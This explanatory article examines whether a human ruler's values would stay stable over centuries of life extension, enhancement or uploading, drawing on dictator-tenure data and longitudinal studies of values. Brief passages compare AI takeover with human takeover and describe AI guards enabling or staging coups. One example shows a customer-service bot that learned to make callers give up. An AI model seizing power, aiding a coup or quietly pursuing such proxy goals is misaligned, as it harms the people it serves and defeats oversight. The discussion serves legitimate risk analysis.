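# Value drift in human rulers who live indefinitely, enhance their minds or upload

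## The claim that human rule keeps human values in charge

Value drift is a change in what a person or system cares about that the earlier self would not endorse, even if fully informed of how it happened. The idea is most familiar from debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers worry that a system will come to pursue goals its makers never chose, but it also applies to people. For example, a politician's values have drifted if they entered office to help the poor and twenty years later care mainly about staying in office. Elections, rivals and death have so far limited the damage such changes can do.

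Those limits might not hold. Some researchers take seriously the idea that advanced AI will let one person or a small group take control of a country or the world. Later technology might then let the same person stop ageing, raise their own intelligence, run as software or rewrite their own motives. Nobody has done any of this on the scale the scenarios require. Measurements of ordinary people and existing machines give some guidance about such a ruler, but the rest is extrapolation and argument.

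Some people who fear both a human dictator and an AI that seizes power for itself would still take the human if they had to choose. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A human ruler starts with human values.
2. Those values last as long as the ruler does.
3. So a future under human rule keeps something that a future under AI rule may lose.

### How well the steps hold up

Step 1 has some support. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson points out that people know the spread of human values fairly well. Most humans like happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship, though some want awful things as well. Future AI systems are much harder to predict, and Davidson allows that one of them might care about something thoroughly alien. Davidson still leans towards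 thinking AI takeover is the less bad of the two. A commenter in the note's forum discussion added that, bodily needs aside, most of what people want is something from other people, whether unconditional love or everyone cowering in fear, and a ruler can have neither if humanity is extinct. Another commenter replied that AI companions could satisfy the same wants just as well. Either way, a ruler's wish for human company protects humanity only while the wish lasts, so this defence of step 1 depends on step 2.

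Step 2 is an assumption. Davidson concedes in a single line that continued human control would not rule out a shift in values, because learning has changed what people care about in the past. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says death naturally limits how long any set of values persists, and argues that without it the same beings, "with the same foundational values", could remain in power indefinitely. It is plausible that they could remain in power, but it does not follow that their values would stay the same.

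The economist Robin Hanson had already made this point against MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argued that immortality is far from sufficient for stable values. He noted that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal but their values often change greatly, that software is immortal but changes and rots, and that individual humans change their values within one lifetime. The last example is the most relevant to a single ruler. A city changes partly because newcomers replace inhabitants who die, and software changes largely because programmers rewrite it. It is an open question how far one person's values would change over an endless life. Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* makes a wider comparison, between an AI with changed values and humanity's own "unaligned descendants".

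Step 2 is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it means that the ruler in year 300 cares about the same things as in year 1. Read loosely, it allows the ruler's values to change a good deal as long as they remain the sort of values humans have. The loose reading is enough for step 3, so evidence that people change as they age does not defeat the argument. A change that took the ruler beyond anything recognisably human would defeat it. But the loose reading supports only a weak conclusion, since Stalin's values were also human values.

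### Terms

*Values* are the things a person or system cares about for their own sake, as its considered choices show. Someone who takes a bus across town every Sunday to sit with a sick brother values the brother and uses the bus only to reach him. A ruler who replaces one tax with another because the first raised no money still has the same values.

Value drift contrasts with *endorsed change*, a change in values, through learning or reflection, that the earlier self would accept as an improvement. For example, a man who grew up thinking that fish feel nothing might read the research and start to care how they die. His younger self would approve of the change if he had read the same research. Even a large change can be endorsed, but it can be hard to determine whether the earlier self would accept it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman,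 says that when a mind learns new facts about a changed world, the difference between drift and an appropriate reaction depends on the goal, though it suggests some practical tests.

The *human range* is the spread of values found among people who have actually lived, including the cruel ones. One large family can include both someone who gives everything away and someone who enjoys frightening small children. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the term in much the same way. An example would be a customer-service bot that was supposed to settle complaints but has learned to make callers give up.

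*Lock-in* is a point after which some feature of the future, such as the values in charge, is very unlikely to change. A town's streets, for example, could be laid out in many ways before it is built, but the layout chosen may still be there two centuries later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define the term by uncertainty. Before lock-in, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have any real chance. On this definition, values can be locked in even though somebody has the power to change them. MacAskill regards a ruler who could have a change of heart and alter society, but won't, as one of the central cases. A ruler can also hold power securely without having fixed values. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later reflect at length, or even give up power, so the future can stay fairly open even when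 nobody can remove the ruler.

### Four technologies and four causes of change

*Life extension* means medicine that slows or stops ageing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think medical progress could eliminate ageing in humans, perhaps with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *Cognitive enhancement* means improving memory, intelligence or speed of thought with drugs, implants, genetic changes or software. Coffee is a weak present-day example.

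An *upload*, or whole brain emulation, is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. It would not age, and its owner could copy it. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. *Self-modification* means deliberately changing one's own desires, beliefs or ways of thinking. People already do this clumsily by changing their friends or reading, meditating, or taking drugs. MacAskill expects that digital people could do it precisely because their preferences would be stored in editable code, and that biological people might eventually be able to do so too.

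To see what these technologies would do to a ruler's values, it helps to know why human values change at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name four typical causes:

- Bodily condition. Starving people, for instance, come to want different things.
- Ageing, which shifts people's goals in partly predictable ways.
- Social pressure to adopt certain values.
- New information, or a new argument.

The paper explains the list by evolution. Humans pursue rough goals, such as food and standing, that tended to go along with having descendants, rather than trying to maximise their number of descendants. The most useful rough goals differ between a hungry person and a fed one, or a young person and an old one, so it is unsurprising that human goals change with circumstances. The paper presents all this briefly, as common observation and without measurements, before discussing AI, but the list is a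 reasonable start.

The table below shows how each of the four causes might apply to each of the four technologies. The entries are inferred from how each technology would work, because nobody has observed its effects on a ruler.

| | Bodily condition | Ageing | Social pressure | New information and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life extension | Weakens it: less illness and frailty | Removes the biological part | Adds centuries of changing company | Strengthens it: more years of learning |
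| Cognitive enhancement | Adds to it: drugs and implants act on the brain directly | Little effect, beyond offsetting mental decline | Unclear | Strengthens it greatly: more arguments, grasped faster |
| Uploading | Removes hunger and illness; adds faults in the model | Removes it | Adds a new sort of company, copies of oneself | Strengthens it if the upload runs fast |
| Self-modification | Removes it, if the ruler edits out the body's pull | Removes it, if the ruler so chooses | Strengthens it: others can press for an edit | Strengthens it or shuts it off |

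Bodily causes of value drift mostly shrink, while causes that work through experience mostly grow. For example, error-correcting codes could keep an upload's stored data exact for a very long time, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that these codes don't protect against changes that arise when the system processes its data correctly. For a mind, that means when it learns and thinks. They count value drift among the drawbacks of using brain emulations to carry out someone's goals, though they think modified emulations might drift less.

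Holding supreme power could weaken the last two causes of drift because, as MacAskill observes, a dictator faces no pressure to justify a moral view and need never meet an opposing one. That supports step 2, if only because it makes the ruler harder to teach. Self-modification, however, adds a fifth cause that has barely existed until now, the ruler's deliberate edits to their own mind, along with any mistakes and side effects. A writer in the forum thread *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues more generally that new forces plainly drive value drift in AI systems and would increasingly do so in people as their technology advances.

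### Three outcomes over 300 years

A ruler's values can change within the human range, change so much that they fall outside it, or stop changing. These three cases are easy to confuse, and a hypothetical ruler may help to distinguish them.

Agnes Holm takes control of the world at fifty-five and stops ageing soon afterwards. In year 1 she loves her two children, believes in her church, takes pride in her country's language and likes people to admire her. She also believes that wrongdoers should suffer, even when it does no good. In year 40 she reads the records of the prisons she built and gives up that last belief. The Agnes of year 1 would have agreed if shown the same records, so this is endorsed change. By year 120 she has lost her faith and stopped speaking to her children, and a century of flattery has made her care about obedience above everything else. The Agnes of year 1 would be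 appalled even if she knew exactly how it happened, so this is drift. Other people have also wanted obedience more than the love of their children, so her values are still human and the loose reading of step 2 still holds. That would be little comfort to her subjects if value fragility is true, which is the claim that pursuing slightly wrong values with great power yields a future worth almost nothing by the right ones.

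In year 130 Agnes uploads, and over the following decades becomes many times more intelligent. By year 210 she no longer cares whether anyone obeys her, or whether anyone is alive. She cares about a property of certain enormous mathematical structures, one that no human language has a word for, and she is clearing farmland to build computers that will produce more of it. Her values are now outside the human range, so Step 2 fails on both readings, although by law and by personal history the same human being is still in charge.

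No study of living people could record that second outcome, because whatever a living person comes to value is within the human range by definition. Changes like those in Agnes's first 120 years happen all the time on a smaller scale, but the case for anything like year 210 has to rest on arguments about minds that nobody has built yet.

In year 230 Agnes begins to worry that she will one day lose interest in her structures. She edits herself so that no argument or experience can weaken the preference, and so that she will always want to keep it. MacAskill describes edits of this kind, in which a religious zealot chooses unshakeable certainty or a party loyalist chooses irrevocable devotion. Agnes's values do not change between year 230 and year 300.

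Freezing a ruler's values preserves whatever values she holds at the time, good or bad. Had Agnes made the same edit in year 1, step 2 would have come true on the strict reading, and her maternal love, piety and national pride would have governed the world for three centuries. So would her belief that wrongdoers ought to suffer, because the prison records of year 40 could no longer have changed her mind. Had she made the edit in year 120, her subjects would have lived permanently under her love of obedience.

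## How long a ruler who does not age could stay in power

The example of Agnes Holm's three centuries in power assumes that nothing would end her rule. A real ruler could die or be removed by a coup, an uprising, an election or an invasion. Medicine that stops ageing mainly reduces the risk of death, so how much it lengthens a reign depends on how soon somebody would have removed the ruler anyway.

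### How dictators lose power now

The best-known estimate comes from Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, who described it in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. This kind of model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the chance of losing power at any given moment. He then used it to estimate how long dictators would rule if they did not age. In the model, their average time in power rose from about 12 years to about 16.

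Sandberg's explanation is that few dictators die at home in bed. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Most dictators lose power to people around them. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) gives figures consistent with this account. It groups national leaders by the number of people whose support each needed to stay in power. Among leaders who needed the fewest supporters, 46% lost power through coups, revolutions and other irregular means, 24% lost it through regular means, 13% died in office, and foreign powers removed 8%.

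The four-year figure is rough. Sandberg said it came from a "little" model he had been playing around with, and five years later Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought paper still listed the results as forthcoming. The figure is also an average over all dictators, including the many who fall early. A researcher whom Meduza (2023) interviewed about long-serving personalist rulers, such as Vladimir Putin, said that after 20 years in office death becomes the main way they leave power. Ending ageing could therefore help a dictator in his twenty-fifth year in power a great deal, though it would not help one killed in a coup after a few months. A commenter on the forum post *Forever Leaders* makes the same point about Stalin, who would probably have benefited from an end to ageing.

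The economist Bryan Caplan puts the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to Wiblin and Harris. Sandberg disagrees, but their estimates are closer than they look because Caplan's is for one exceptionally secure ruler and Sandberg's is for the typical ruler. Secure rulers matter more for value drift over centuries, since no others would last that long.

Dictators have been getting older even without any treatment for ageing. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders have stayed at around 55. He compared three explanations and found that longer lives and a lower risk of removal accounted for the rise better than a later start in office. The two risks that limit a dictator's rule, death and removal, therefore seem to have fallen already.

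When a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012 and found the regime intact through the following year in 87% of cases. But a regime can survive while its aims change. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argued that succession is the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts, and that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A ruler who never died would not have to hand power to someone with different ideas.

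### Why an ageing ruler is easier to overthrow

A ruler's risk of being overthrown depends partly on how soon supporters expect the ruler to die. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that an autocrat's supporters stay loyal because they expect future favours. An established autocrat has already dismissed the backers they distrust, so those who remain can count on keeping their places, whereas a new ruler would probably replace many of them. But the leader must live long enough to hand out the favours, so supporters who expect the leader to die soon have much less reason to stop a coup or fire on a crowd. The paper's examples are the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, both chronically ill when they fell.

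To test the idea, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recorded the cause of death of every leader who died within ten years of leaving office. They assumed that close supporters would probably have noticed a chronic illness such as cancer. In the year when such an illness would kill them, leaders faced nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of domestic overthrow. Leaders close to death from other natural causes faced about two and a half times a healthy leader's risk. Deaths in office did not count as overthrows. Being ten years older separately raised the risk of domestic removal by about 20%.

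Economic growth rose, on average, as chronically ill leaders got closer to death, which is evidence against the idea that sick leaders fall because they govern badly. The rise fits the paper's prediction that ailing leaders spend more to keep their supporters.

A treatment for ageing would probably lower a ruler's risk of removal as well as the risk of death. But impatient rivals could push the risk of removal back up. Sandberg remarks that the would-be dictators around a leader may eventually get fed up with waiting. A deputy who hopes to inherit power in ten years has a reason to be patient, but would lose that reason if the ruler did not age. Nobody can measure how strong this effect would be, because every leader in the databases aged.

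### The two risks together

Suppose each year a ruler has a fixed chance *r* of being removed and a fixed chance *d* of dying in office. The average length of rule is then 1/(*r* + *d*) years. The table compares a ruler who has a 2% yearly risk of death with one who never dies.

| Yearly risk of removal | Average rule with a 2% risk of death | Average rule without death | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
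| 10% | 8.3 years | 10 years | 1.7 years |
| 6% | 12.5 years | 16.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 1% | 33 years | 100 years | 67 years |
| 0.1% | 48 years | 1,000 years | 952 years |

The 6% row comes close to Sandberg's result of four extra years on a base of about 12. At the risks dictators face today, ending ageing should therefore add only a little time in power, and political measures can add more. *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* (Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt, 2021) studied leaders from 1875 to 2015 and found that abolishing constitutional term limits cut a leader's risk of removal by over 40%. Some of that may be because a leader has to survive for a while before changing a constitution. Taken at face value, a 40% cut would move a ruler from the first row to the second. This would give a mortal ruler about four more years, while ending death alone would give less than two.

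Sandberg proposes term limits to stop people from holding on to jobs indefinitely, but they will do little to constrain a dictator who can abolish them.

The bottom row describes a ruler who is almost impossible to overthrow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how this could happen. A coup needs soldiers or security forces to take part or stand aside. If AI systems that reliably shared the ruler's goals replaced them, no human guard could change sides, and a large enough gap in power would also make a popular uprising hopeless. The 0.1% is an assumption made for the calculation, and no study has estimated the real figure. The figure also depends on the AI systems' loyalty, because an AI guard with its own goals could stage a coup too.

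Under these assumptions, a mortal ruler has about a 1 in 580 chance of lasting 300 years, as Agnes did, while a ruler who cannot die has a 74% chance. With a 6% annual risk of removal, the row closest to Sandberg's result, even that ruler's chance would be about 1 in 115 million. Life extension and secure rule together therefore raise the chance of such a long reign far more than either does alone.

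Fixed risks are a simplification. A constant 2% risk is too low for a mortal ruler, since someone who took power at 55 would be 103 after 48 years. A ruler who doesn't age can still die in a plane crash, so 1,000 years is too long without protection against accidents, such as a stored copy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that the risk of removal also changes, roughly halving for the most narrowly supported autocrats each time their years in office quadruple. This decline comes from regular forms of removal, while the risk of a coup or revolution stays fairly level.

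### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler can build up near-perfect security in stages. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably keep power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure a further 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The start of the process may look unremarkable, and Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that nobody involved needs a long-term plan. The same process could serve good ends, for example if a one-month pause in AI development gives a government time to see that it needs another month. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that working in stages also spreads the required resources over time and lets the ruler begin before all the technology exists.

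Whether the process leads to permanent rule depends on how fast the risk falls. MacAskill gives no figures, but suppose the ruler has a 5% chance of losing power in the first period and halves the risk in every period after that. The chance of surviving all of them is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × 0.99375 × … ≈ 0.90.

Adding up the risks gives nearly the same answer. The sum of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on is 10%, so the chance of ever losing power is at most 10%.

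If the risk of losing power stays at 5% in every period, the chance of remaining in power for *n* periods is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is 60% after ten periods and 1% after ninety, and it approaches zero, so the ruler is certain to lose power eventually. Even a steadily falling risk may not be enough to prevent this. If the risk fell to a half of 5%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the risks would still add up without limit and the ruler would still eventually lose power.

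A ruler who fails to reach escape velocity could still stay in power for longer than all of recorded history. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before. At a constant 5% risk per period, the ruler would have about an even chance of getting through 13 periods, or some 82,000 years.

Ageing would interrupt this process for any one person. A ruler who started at 55 would be 85 after the first two periods and 125 after the third. They could take power without life extension but would need it within about 30 years.

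### How close life extension is

As of December 2026, nobody can stop human ageing. Sandberg said in 2018 that treatments aimed at ageing itself were starting to work really well in the laboratory, and that researchers knew ways to intervene in most of the underlying processes. But he expected these treatments to take a long while to reach the clinic.

AI could shorten the wait for technology that stops aging. MacAskill argues that the prospect of an indefinite lifespan would give people in power a stronger motive to keep it. A ruler who expects to be alive in 2300 has a selfish reason to care who governs then, while one who expects to die at 85 would care only for the sake of some cause beyond themselves.

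Rulers have long been interested in extending their lives. Stalin had a life-extension programme meant to make him immortal, according to Wiblin and Harris. In early September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living for ever, as Krotoski recounts in *To them, ageing is a technical problem* (2025). The conversation is evidence that they would like to live longer, but not that medicine can make this possible. Putin has been in power for more than 20 years, which puts him among the rulers with the most to gain.

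### Rivals from outside

Lock-in escape velocity requires every source of risk to keep shrinking. Hanson objects that the risk from alien civilisations won't. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely agree, and name alien civilisations as the main exception to their claim that a dominant institution could preserve itself. The objection works against claims that a ruler could stay in power forever, but it would be little help to the ruler's subjects, who could still live under the same person for a million years.

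Hanson also doubts that ageless people would produce a single ruler. It is easy to imagine immortals competing with each other. Biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. A dictator who controls one country among many has human rivals, who can act much sooner than aliens. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other states destroyed it.

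Free countries can also weaken a dictatorship without invading it. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would end that pressure, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses the same worry.

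If a ruler had no outside rivals left on Earth, the remaining threat would come from within. In *Will World Government Rot?* Hanson grants that a government without outside competition would be freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, but asks whether it would also decay, as some large systems do. There has never been a world government, so there is no record of how long such decay would take or whether an ageless ruler would slow or speed it.

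## How a person's values change over decades and centuries

A ruler who had stopped ageing and was nearly impossible to overthrow could reign for centuries. No study can show what would happen to that ruler's values, since nobody has lived much past 120. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who questioned the same people repeatedly, in a few cases over more than half a century.

### What the longest studies found

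Most of these studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that compares people's positions at two dates. Suppose researchers rank a thousand people by how religious they are, then rank them again twenty years later. The correlation is 1 if everyone has kept their place, and about 0 if the old ranking doesn't help predict the new one. The very long studies measure personality traits, such as how anxious or hard-working someone is, which overlap with values but are not the same. Studies of values cover shorter periods.

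The longest trait study began in Scotland around 1950, when teachers rated 1,208 children aged about 14 on six characteristics, including self-confidence, perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same scales and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*). The later ratings showed no significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings on any of the six characteristics. The highest correlation was .12, for stability of moods. A more complex model, which tried to remove the effect of each group's rating habits, raised that to .26 and gave .22 for conscientiousness. Both estimates are imprecise, and the .26 could plausibly be anything from .02 to .50.

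More of a 14-year-old may survive to 77 than the low correlations suggest. Teachers gave only one rating per characteristic, and in old age the participants' own ratings correlated only .26 to .48 with those of their friends and relatives. If two descriptions of the same 77-year-old agree no better than that, a correlation across 63 years can't be high. Personality also changes fastest in youth, so 14 is a poor starting point for thinking about someone who takes power at 55. An older study that Harris and colleagues cite is closer to that case. It gave 281 middle-aged men a personality test in 1947. Thirty years later 99 of them took it again, and the correlations on its 13 scales ranged from .28 to .74.

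Raw correlations understate stability because questionnaires are noisy. People who fill in the same one twice within a year get different scores even if they have hardly changed. Replication Index's *Personality over Time* (2021), a review on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, separates noise from real change by comparing a short interval with a long one. One of its examples is a study of engaged couples that the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly began in the 1930s. The couples filled in a questionnaire about six values, then did so again some twenty years later. For religious values, the correlation was .75 over one year and .60 over twenty. Noise lowers both figures by the same proportion, so the real stability over the extra 19 years was .60/.75 = .80, or about .988 per year. Social values were the least stable, at .961 per year.

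With the same correction, decades of trait studies give a year-to-year correlation of about .98, which implies .82 after ten years and about .45 after forty. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Schwaba and Zheng, 2022), a meta-analysis, found that the average person's traits change slightly less over a lifetime than earlier estimates suggested, although emotional stability rises more. It also found that maladaptive traits are less stable than adaptive ones. If this is also true of rulers, some of their worst traits may be among the less permanent.

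There is less evidence on values themselves. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* names only two earlier research teams that followed adults' values over a large part of life. One of these teams published *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which tracked 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. It used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of basic values, which includes security, power, achievement and benevolence. The average correlation between earlier and later scores was .53 for consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and .44 over the full 12 years.

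Most of the gap between .44 and a perfect 1 therefore appeared within about a year, which suggests measurement noise. Applying Schimmack's correction to the Dutch figures gives a yearly stability of about .98, close to the results from couples who first answered in the 1930s. The wish to dominate seems about as stable as values overall. Power had the lowest 12-year correlation of any value, .38, but its one-year correlations were low too, and its corrected yearly stability is also about .98.

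These are averages, but a ruler is one person. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each participant ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation between the two rankings was .61, but for a quarter of people it was below .47, and one person's order had almost completely reversed. Noise accounts for some of that variation, but a forecast for one ruler would still be much less certain than a forecast for a population.

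*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used an 18-year study of 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers and a 26-year national survey of 19,566 people. In both studies, people's values kept changing after early adulthood, when many researchers had thought they settled, though more slowly than in childhood and youth. As people got older, they cared more about others' welfare and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

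An ageless ruler might not mellow in the same way. The German results mostly concern people between their twenties and forties, and part of the change may have causes that a ruler could avoid. Schwartz's list of likely causes, which Leijen and colleagues quote, includes physical decline and life events such as parenthood and retirement. It also includes wars, famines and economic crises, and a ruler who lived for 300 years would see many more of those than anyone has so far.

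A ruler's strongest commitments would probably outlast the minor ones. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,875 Australian adults, taken twice, two years apart. The values people considered more important tended to be more stable, while personality traits showed no such pattern. This suggests that Agnes Holm, the hypothetical ruler introduced earlier, would keep her commitments to her children and her church longer than her milder preferences, though two years is a short test.

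### Two models for longer periods

Researchers have two main models of what happens as the interval grows. In the decay model, everything about a person can change, so the correlation keeps shrinking towards zero. In the plateau model, part of a person never changes, so the correlation falls only to the level which that part supports. One formula covers both:

r(t) = s + (1 − s)a^t

Here r(t) is the correlation between people's positions now and their positions *t* years later, corrected for noise. The stable share, *s*, is the fraction of the differences among people that comes from things that never change. The yearly rate, *a*, is the correlation from one year to the next in everything else. If *s* is 0, the formula gives the decay model. If *s* is above 0, r(t) approaches *s* over time because a^t approaches 0.

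*Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) pooled long-term studies and estimated the stable share at 83% for personality traits, but only 44% to 58% for self-esteem, life satisfaction and mood. It did not estimate the stable share for values. The table shows what several published figures imply for 100 and 500 years. Where the stable share is above zero, the table uses a yearly rate of .98 for the rest.

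| Basis | *s* | *a* | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's couples, social values | 0 | .961 | .02 | below .001 |
| Trait studies in Replication Index | 0 | .98 | .13 | below .001 |
| Kelly's couples, religious values | 0 | .988 | .30 | .002 |
| Half of the differences stable | .50 | .98 | .57 | .50 |
| Traits in Anusic and Schimmack | .83 | .98 | .85 | .83 |

Under the decay model, a ruler's values in year 1 would not help predict their values in year 500. With a stable share of 83%, they would predict the values in year 500 as well as they would predict values ten years later under the decay model.

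Comparing correlations over short and long periods tests the models against each other. If change simply accumulates, the correlation over a long period should equal the product of the correlations over its parts. Replication Index applies this test to a study that followed people from the start of college to the end, and then to the age of 40. The correlations for the two parts were .68 and .62, which multiply to .42, but the correlation over the whole period was .55. The researchers had already corrected for noise, so something in these people had not changed.

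A different dataset suggests that the stable share is smaller than 83%. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) analyses an American survey that questioned the same adults three times, about ten years apart. Correlations were a little lower over twenty years than over ten. For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, they were .78 and .80 over the two separate decades and .72 over the full twenty years. The original estimate for older adults was that correlations level off very quickly, with a stable share of about 80%. If that were right, the twenty-year correlations would have been as high as the ten-year ones.

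The same survey also suggests slower decay, with a yearly stability above .99 after correction. James Conley, whose 1984 analysis had produced the .98 figure, suggested in a comment that people's practice with a repeated questionnaire had inflated the new figure. The small difference compounds over time, so that after a century a yearly rate of .98 leaves a correlation of .13, while .99 leaves .37.

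Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, explain why no single correlation can show whether the stability of a trait eventually falls to zero or levels off. They fitted two curves to a set of adult trait correlations that averaged about .65. Both fitted, though one fell to zero and the other levelled off at about .55. They then assembled results from 124 samples with about 50,000 participants. The correlation between neuroticism at age one and neuroticism at later ages declined as the gap grew, but levelled off at about .20 to .30. This favours the second curve, although the neuroticism data they present end at age 30.

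Their own model combines three processes. Chance events, such as losing a job or a relative, push people in unpredictable directions. People also choose and shape their surroundings, which reinforce their existing traits. For example, a distrustful person may pick untrustworthy friends and become more distrustful. Finally, some influences, such as genes, stay constant and keep pulling a person back towards the same place. In the long run, these constant influences stop the correlation from falling to zero.

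The influences that keep a person's values stable probably wouldn't all stay constant for 500 years. A person's genes would, unless somebody edited them. But some of the stability seen in a forty-year study may come from a person's country, language or circle of friends, which change over centuries. The level at which stability plateaus could therefore be lower for an ageless ruler than any estimate from ordinary lives. However, a ruler has far more control over their surroundings than most people. Agnes could keep her church's doctrine and her court's manners exactly as they were when she took power, which might hold her own values steadier.

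### Movement within the human range

A ruler could still have human values even if the correlation fell to zero, because the correlation measures only how well people keep their positions relative to one another. If the most devout and least devout members of a village gradually swapped positions, the correlation would collapse, but the village would contain the same mixture of belief and unbelief as before. In the decay model, a ruler after 500 years is like someone picked at random from the population, who could be extremely kind or sadistic but would still be within the normal human range.

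The formula must give this result because it assumes that the overall spread of values stays the same. It is therefore not evidence about whether a ruler would remain within the human range.

High correlations can be misleading too. If everybody in the German surveys had lost interest in power at the same speed, nobody's rank would have changed and the correlation would have been 1.

The choice of model matters a great deal for rulers with extreme values. Suppose a ruler wants power more than 99.9% of people do, which is about three standard deviations above the average. The best guess for their position after *t* years is three times r(t). Under the decay model, r(t) is .13 after a century, so the best guess is 0.4 standard deviations above average, or above about 65% of people. With a stable share of 83%, it is still above more than 99% of people. So if the decay model is right, time alone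 would tend to make both cruel and kind rulers more ordinary. The calculation leaves out the effects of holding power, which might easily outweigh this tendency.

None of these studies separates drift from endorsed change. Someone who lost their faith after years of careful reading counts the same as someone who lost it after making cynical friends. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask whether the earlier self would have accepted the change. Earlier selves would surely have accepted some of the measured change, so the correlations do not directly measure drift.

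### Methuselah and the question of who is ruling

If most of a ruler's values and memories had been replaced, people might reasonably ask whether the same person was still in charge. The philosopher David Lewis discussed a case of this kind in "Survival and Identity" (1976), using the example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible.

Lewis thought that what matters in survival is a mental link between earlier and later stages of a life. NYU's *Lewis* (2001), a course handout on his paper, explains that the link includes thoughts, beliefs, desires and character traits as well as experiences. The later ones must descend from the earlier ones in the right way. For Lewis, a person is the longest stretch of life in which every stage has this link to every other.

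If Methuselah's links last for 137 years, a figure Lewis chose for illustration, then his first 137 years make up one person, and the 137 years that begin on his first birthday make up another, who shares nearly all of the same life. Greene (2017) summarises the idea in *Value in Very Long Lives* by saying that what seems to be one very old man may really be many people with overlapping stages. About seven such people would fit end to end in Methuselah's life. On the same figure, the Agnes who rules in year 300 is not the person who took power, though there was no day on which one replaced the other.

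Derek Parfit, who disagreed with Lewis about identity, offers a less drastic description. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, distinguishes two relations:

- *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. It comes in degrees.
- *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links. Each step in the chain must be strong enough, but the two ends may have nothing directly in common.

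Agnes in year 300 could be fully continuous with Agnes in year 1 but hardly connected to her. She would still be the same person on the standard psychological theory of identity, which doesn't require connectedness. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts this theory with Lewis's view.

Parfit thinks connectedness affects how much people should care about their own future. He argues that it need not be irrational to care less about one's distant future because fewer of one's present hopes, plans, loves and ideals will survive into it. That weakens the selfish interest, mentioned earlier, that an ageless ruler would have in who governs in 2300. A ruler who agreed with Parfit might regard the person governing in 2300 as something like a distant relative.

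Whether the changed ruler is in effect a successor depends mainly on what share of a person's values is stable. If the decay model is right, a ruler who never dies slowly goes through a change of ideas similar to the one succession brings. An heir whom Agnes chose in year 1 for agreeing with her might be closer to her original values than she would be a century later. But if most of a person's values are stable, no heir is likely to be as close to Agnes's original values as she is.

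A slow succession of this kind would also be harder to resist. When a dictator dies, people know that somebody new will take over, and rival factions can fight over who it should be. Agnes's officials would see a ruler only slightly different from last year's, so they might never find a moment to object.

### Forgetting without losing one's concerns

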